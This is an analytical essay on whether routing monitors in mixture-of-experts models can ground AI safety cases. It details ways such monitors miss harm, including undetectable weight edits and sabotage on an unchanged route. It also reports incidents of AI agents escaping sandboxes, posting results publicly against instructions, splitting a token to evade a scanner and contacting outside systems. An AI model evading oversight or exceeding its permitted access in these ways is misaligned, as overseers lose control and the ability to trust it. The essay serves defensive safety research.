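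A defeater is a reason why the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, if the dose tests covered only adults, perfect scores would be weak evidence about children. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters for a worked example about a company called RobotCorp. One is that two claims meant to support the case separately rest on the same evaluation method, so a flaw in the method would weaken both. Another is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using an AI agent, which no further evidence could rule out. An open defeater shows where a case needs more evidence or a better argument, but it doesn't make the whole case fail.

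Developers and government AI safety institutes have taken an interest in safety cases since about 2024. Their cases mostly argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it would not try (trustworthiness). How much a defeater weakens a case depends on which of these arguments the case uses. Many of the defeaters in the RobotCorp example would defeat an argument from inability alone, but they matter less in that example because the case also relies on control.

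*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each new level of capability.

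### Evidence from inside the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, relies on defence in depth, using several safeguards that can each limit the damage if another fails. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that staff can respond. OpenAI relies particularly on isolation and monitoring during training because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It also tests how easy a model is to monitor. A model that cheats is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to do so.

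Developers also use signals from inside their models. The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) uses activation probes as its first stage. In earlier work, Anthropic used simple linear probes to recognise prompts that would make a deliberately backdoored model misbehave. Those probes read the residual stream, not the routing.

A safety case based only on routing would most resemble one based on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which an overseer reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines how such a case could work. The developer first argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing down its intermediate steps. If that is true, finding no dangerous reasoning in the text is strong evidence that the model is not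 pursuing a dangerous plan.

A developer can test the first step by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning and seeing which tasks it can no longer do. A developer can't switch off routing in the same way, because an MoE model has to run some experts on every token. The nearest equivalent would be to record the routing on harmless tasks, force the model to keep to it, and test whether the model can still do something dangerous. Zhang and colleagues came fairly close to this experiment when they held most of the routing in place and still changed the models' behaviour. A model might not be able to do the same by itself, but their result counts against arguing that a model can't do something dangerous without changing its routing.

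### A routing-only case in five premises

The best argument for relying on a routing monitor has five premises:

1. Every dangerous behaviour depends on a control pathway.
2. The monitor sees all of those pathways.
3. Its readings reflect what causes the behaviour.
4. The readings stay reliable on new inputs and after further training.
5. Anything the monitor cannot see can do only limited harm.

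If all five are true, an overseer can treat a monitor's lack of alarms as evidence that the model is safe to use. The fifth can make up for gaps in the others, since a pathway the monitor misses matters less if it can't lead to much harm.

Supporters can point out that a routing monitor has little data to read. A log of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses for a million tokens would take about 240 megabytes. Storing the hidden state at each layer for the same tokens would take about 197 gigabytes, roughly 800 times as much. The monitor could also be useful without revealing everything the model is doing. For example, an alarm for chemical weapons could help even if it could not distinguish one nerve agent from another, or a working recipe from a faulty one.

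### Do dangerous behaviours have their own pathways?

The first premise, read loosely, is true of any MoE model, because a router chooses which experts process each token. But the monitor can detect danger only if dangerous behaviour changes the control signals in a recognisable way, which is much less certain. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) explains that each expert in an MoE layer works as a separate memory, so its own weights determine what it contributes once the router has chosen it.

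The traced refusal pathways in dense models are the supporters' best evidence. Phi-4-mini stopped refusing most harmful requests when Frank removed ten attention heads, so at least one safety behaviour depends heavily on a few components. However, the danger comes when refusal fails to activate, and the refusal heads also show little activity when someone makes a harmless request, such as for a bread recipe. A monitor watching these heads would need another way to recognise that a request was harmful and that the model should have refused it.

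Checking the second premise requires a list of all the relevant pathways, and researchers don't know how to make one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. Neurons and attention heads can each respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span several layers. They also cite evidence that attention patterns can be misleading.

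Logging every expert choice would still leave out attention, the gates inside each expert, and any shared experts that run on every token. Recording these too would make the monitor more complete, but the developer would give up the small, readable record that made it attractive, because a complete log of the gates' inputs would hold the same content as the hidden state and be no easier to read.

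### Will the readings stay reliable?

Supporters can fairly reject the third premise as too strict for an alarm, which can use a signal that accompanies dangerous behaviour without causing it. The router scores that Du and colleagues used to predict reasoning errors seem to be mostly signals of this kind.

Without the third premise, the safety case depends more on the fourth, because a mere correlation can disappear in a new situation. For example, Yang and colleagues' routing detector missed most requests of one kind when its training had not included them.

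A developer could add more examples, but would have to anticipate which ones to add. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and behaved in ways that tests had not covered. On one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran, and then posted the results to GitHub, a public site. Earlier models had given up at the same restriction. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour in advance.

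Further training can also invalidate a monitor's calibration. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, changed 1,000 facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the experts selected before and after. With ordinary fine-tuning of a single early layer, the overlap in layers 11 to 40 was about 24 to 30 percent, meaning that roughly three or four of the original eight experts remained in use. A monitor calibrated on the original model would therefore have been reading a largely different signal. This fine-tuning was unusually damaging, since it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, so routine updates may have smaller effects.

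The overlap was almost as low, at 25 to 31 percent, on prompts about facts that Gu and colleagues had not tried to change. A monitor could therefore have detected that someone had retrained the model, but could not have used the size of the shift to find the altered facts. If the developer then recalibrated the monitor on the updated model, the monitor would treat the routing for the altered facts as normal.

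Penalising a model during training for setting off the monitor could be worse, because the model might learn to represent the same content in directions that the routers ignore. This is an inference from the architecture, but OpenAI's account of monitoring has a section on the related problem of encouraging models to hide or evade.

### Can anything limit the unseen harm?

The fifth premise has the least support from research on routing. Content that doesn't affect routing still reaches the experts, and it can be just as dangerous as content that does.

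The limit would have to come from outside the monitor. A developer can isolate the model, restrict its tools, keep hazardous material out of its training data, or require a person to approve its actions. Any of these might make the fifth premise true for a particular use. For example, a model that suggests film titles and has no tools could do little harm however it routed its tokens. But the restrictions would then be the main evidence of safety, and the routing monitor would add little.

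Restrictions can also fail. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them offline during an internal cybersecurity test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone making a safety case for a capable agent could not just assume that isolation would contain whatever the monitor missed.

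### What would pass unseen

At least five kinds of problem could get past a routing-only monitor. Researchers have demonstrated some of them, while others follow from how networks work or are still inferences:

| What the monitor would miss | Status | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact used on a normal route | Shown, with slight changes in routing | Factual tests and expert review |
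| Dangerous knowledge that nothing has called on | Follows from how networks run | Attempts to draw it out before release |
| A different answer or aim on the same route | Partly shown for answers, inferred for aims | Text monitors and tools that read hidden states |
| A decision spread over many weak gates | Inferred | A classifier trained on examples of the behaviour |
| Content that affects control only later | Shown between layers, inferred for long tasks | Monitors that follow a whole task |

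False facts have the most direct evidence. Let $k_n$ be the key that expert *n* computes from its input, $W_n$ its output matrix and $g_n$ its weight from the router. Adding a change $\Delta_n$ to each output matrix gives

$$\sum_n g_n (W_n + \Delta_n)\,k_n = \sum_n g_n W_n k_n + \sum_n g_n \Delta_n k_n.$$

The last term can change the answer, but it doesn't affect the router that chose the experts. It can affect routers in later layers, because it becomes part of their input. To limit this, Gu and colleagues restrict each $\Delta_n$ to directions that a set of other prompts hardly uses, so the edited experts return nearly the same output as before on those prompts.

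After 1,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the new answer on 99.3 percent of the edited prompts, up from 13.3 percent before. It also did so on 94.1 percent of reworded prompts. Expert choices changed only slightly:

| Layers | Overlap on edited facts | Overlap on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| 21–30 | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| 31–40 | 89.9% | 90.2% |

An overlap of 88 percent means that about 7.5 of the eight original experts remained. The overlap was only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower for the edited facts than for the others, so a monitor for large routing changes would have had almost no signal for distinguishing a new falsehood from an unchanged fact.

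The routing still differed slightly, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could learn to recognise the differences. Small differences can add up if they are consistent. But an overseer would need examples of the false facts to train such a classifier, and could use those examples to check the model's answers directly.

The method is also less effective in some models. In gpt-oss-20b, it changed 95.9 percent of the answers to the edited prompts but only 44.1 percent of the answers to reworded ones. If someone altered a fact in that model, a user who phrased the question differently might still get the original answer.

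Routing monitors would miss knowledge that the model hasn't used, which is clear without an experiment. If nobody had asked for a nerve-agent recipe, years of routing logs could contain no trace of it. The monitor might respond when someone did ask, but by then the overseer would be relying on it to detect the request in time. A safety case that claims the model lacks the knowledge would need tests that try to elicit it.

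Zhang and colleagues' experiments only partly demonstrate that a model's answer can change while its route stays the same, because the experiments left some layers unprotected. A model's aims are harder to study than its answers. For example, a model might write a website's password-checking code and deliberately leave a weakness in it. The programming language, the file and most of the words would be the same as in honest work, so the model might use nearly the same experts. The trials of routing detectors did not cover this kind of sabotage.

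A decision can also be spread across many gates, with no single one that a person could watch. If hundreds of gates each change slightly, each may stay within its usual range while their combined effect changes the output. A trained classifier may be able to add up the changes, so this problem mainly affects monitors that check a few named components or alert on unusual individual readings. In the models Frank compared, the most influential attention heads had weaker effects in the larger ones, which is indirect evidence that the problem grows with model size.

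A monitor of actions showed the same weakness with OpenAI's long-running model. A scanner had blocked the model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole string never reached the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A monitor that scores the routing of one token of text or one request at a time could fail in much the same way.

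A routing monitor could miss information that affects the model only later. Ye and colleagues found that information with no effect on one router often influences the next, so a monitor that reads every layer gets several chances to detect it, unless the information first matters in the last layer. On long tasks, a model could also read a condition early, such as "after the audit is over", then retrieve it through attention and act on it thousands of tokens later. The routing might change at that point, but the earlier routing records might contain no warning.

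### Two models, one route and two doses

A routing log can fail completely, even in a simple case. Suppose a hospital program asks a model for a drug's daily dose in milligrams and accepts a single number. The correct answer is 5. Model A gives "5" a score of 6 and "50" a score of 3. If these are the only candidates, it chooses "5" with about 95 percent probability.

Model B is a copy of Model A with one change in its last layer. When the question about this drug reaches that layer, the router gives one expert a weight of 0.4. Let $k$ be the key that this expert computes for the question. Someone edits the expert's output matrix by adding

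$$\Delta = \frac{u\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k},$$

where $u$ is a vector that raises the score of "50" by 10 and leaves the score of "5" unchanged. Since $\Delta k = u$, the edit adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the score of "50", leaving aside the final normalisation:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen, at every layer | The same | The same |
| Router scores, at every layer | The same | The same |
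| Score of "5" | 6 | 6 |
| Score of "50" | 3 | 7 |
| Probability of "50" | 5% | 73% |

The last router chooses its experts before any of them run, and in an ordinary transformer the last layer's output is used only to compute the final word scores. The edit therefore cannot change any router's input, so the two models produce identical routing logs for any given text.

A detector that sees only the log has to give the same result for both models, however well its designers train it. If it raises an alarm when Model B answers "50", it also raises one when Model A correctly answers "5".

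If the program allowed a longer answer, the chosen number would become part of the text, and the later routing could differ. But Model A would produce the same log as Model B if given the same text. An overseer would learn from the log only that the text contains "50", which is already in the transcript, and 50 milligrams may be a normal dose of some other drug.

Researchers do not appear to have tried this edit. The logs would match because of the network's design, but changing the dose without affecting other answers might be difficult, because any question that gives the expert a similar key would also push the model towards "50". Gu and colleagues designed a method to avoid such side effects, but the score for leaving unrelated answers alone still fell from 84.5 to 81.0 percent.

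The hidden states are also identical until the last expert runs, so a probe on any earlier layer would miss the error too. If someone made the change in an early layer instead, as Gu and colleagues did, the hidden states would differ from there on, and a tool that reads them might detect the change. In either case, a pharmacist could catch the wrong dose, as could a program that compares each answer with an approved range.

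A checksum, a short code calculated from all the weights, would reveal that someone had altered the file, but it would not help if Model B had learned the wrong dose from a mistake in its original training data. An overseer also couldn't tell from the log whether the error came from bad data, tampering or an attempt by the model to cause harm.

### What a routing monitor could still do

An overseer could use a routing monitor as an alarm without treating the lack of an alert as proof of safety. This avoids the hardest premises of a safety case, because an alarm can be useful even if it misses some dangerous behaviour and nobody understands why it works. Its alerts still have to be right often enough that people respond, and come early enough that they have time to act.

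Even a very fast routing alarm would do little to prevent harm without a quick way to stop the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

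Given the evidence, a routing monitor is better used for triage, with a slower check on whatever it flags, than for automatic blocking. OpenAI's monitoring works this way, starting with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

A developer that can run probes on hidden states has little reason to limit the first stage to routing, because those states contain everything the routers respond to and more. Routing has a clearer advantage when storage is limited or when an outsider can't be given access to the rest of the model. A developer might keep routing logs for months and search them after an incident, long after it would have deleted the hidden states. It would have to protect the logs as carefully as the conversations, since a decoder can recover much of the text from the logs.

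An outside auditor could also run the same prompts at regular intervals and compare which experts the router chooses. A large shift would suggest the developer had retrained or replaced the model without saying so. Gu and colleagues' figures suggest this check would catch crude fine-tuning but could easily miss a careful edit.

A routing monitor used alongside other safeguards is most useful if it fails on different cases than they do. Suppose it and a text monitor each miss one harmful request in ten. If their errors are independent, one harmful request in 100 gets past both. If both were trained on the same benchmark and miss the same requests, the combination still misses one in ten. The shared benchmark is then the same kind of defeater as the shared evaluation method in the RobotCorp example, so a developer would have to measure how often the monitors fail together.

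The developer would also need to test the monitor in conditions close to real use. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. A routing monitor would need tests like these after every substantial update, because its readings might no longer mean the same thing.

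In the hospital's safety case, the developer might then claim that the routing monitor flags at least 90 percent of the harmful requests in a stated set of tests, and that staff review each alert within a stated time. The claim that no patient receives ten times the correct dose would have to depend on the pharmacist and the approved range.
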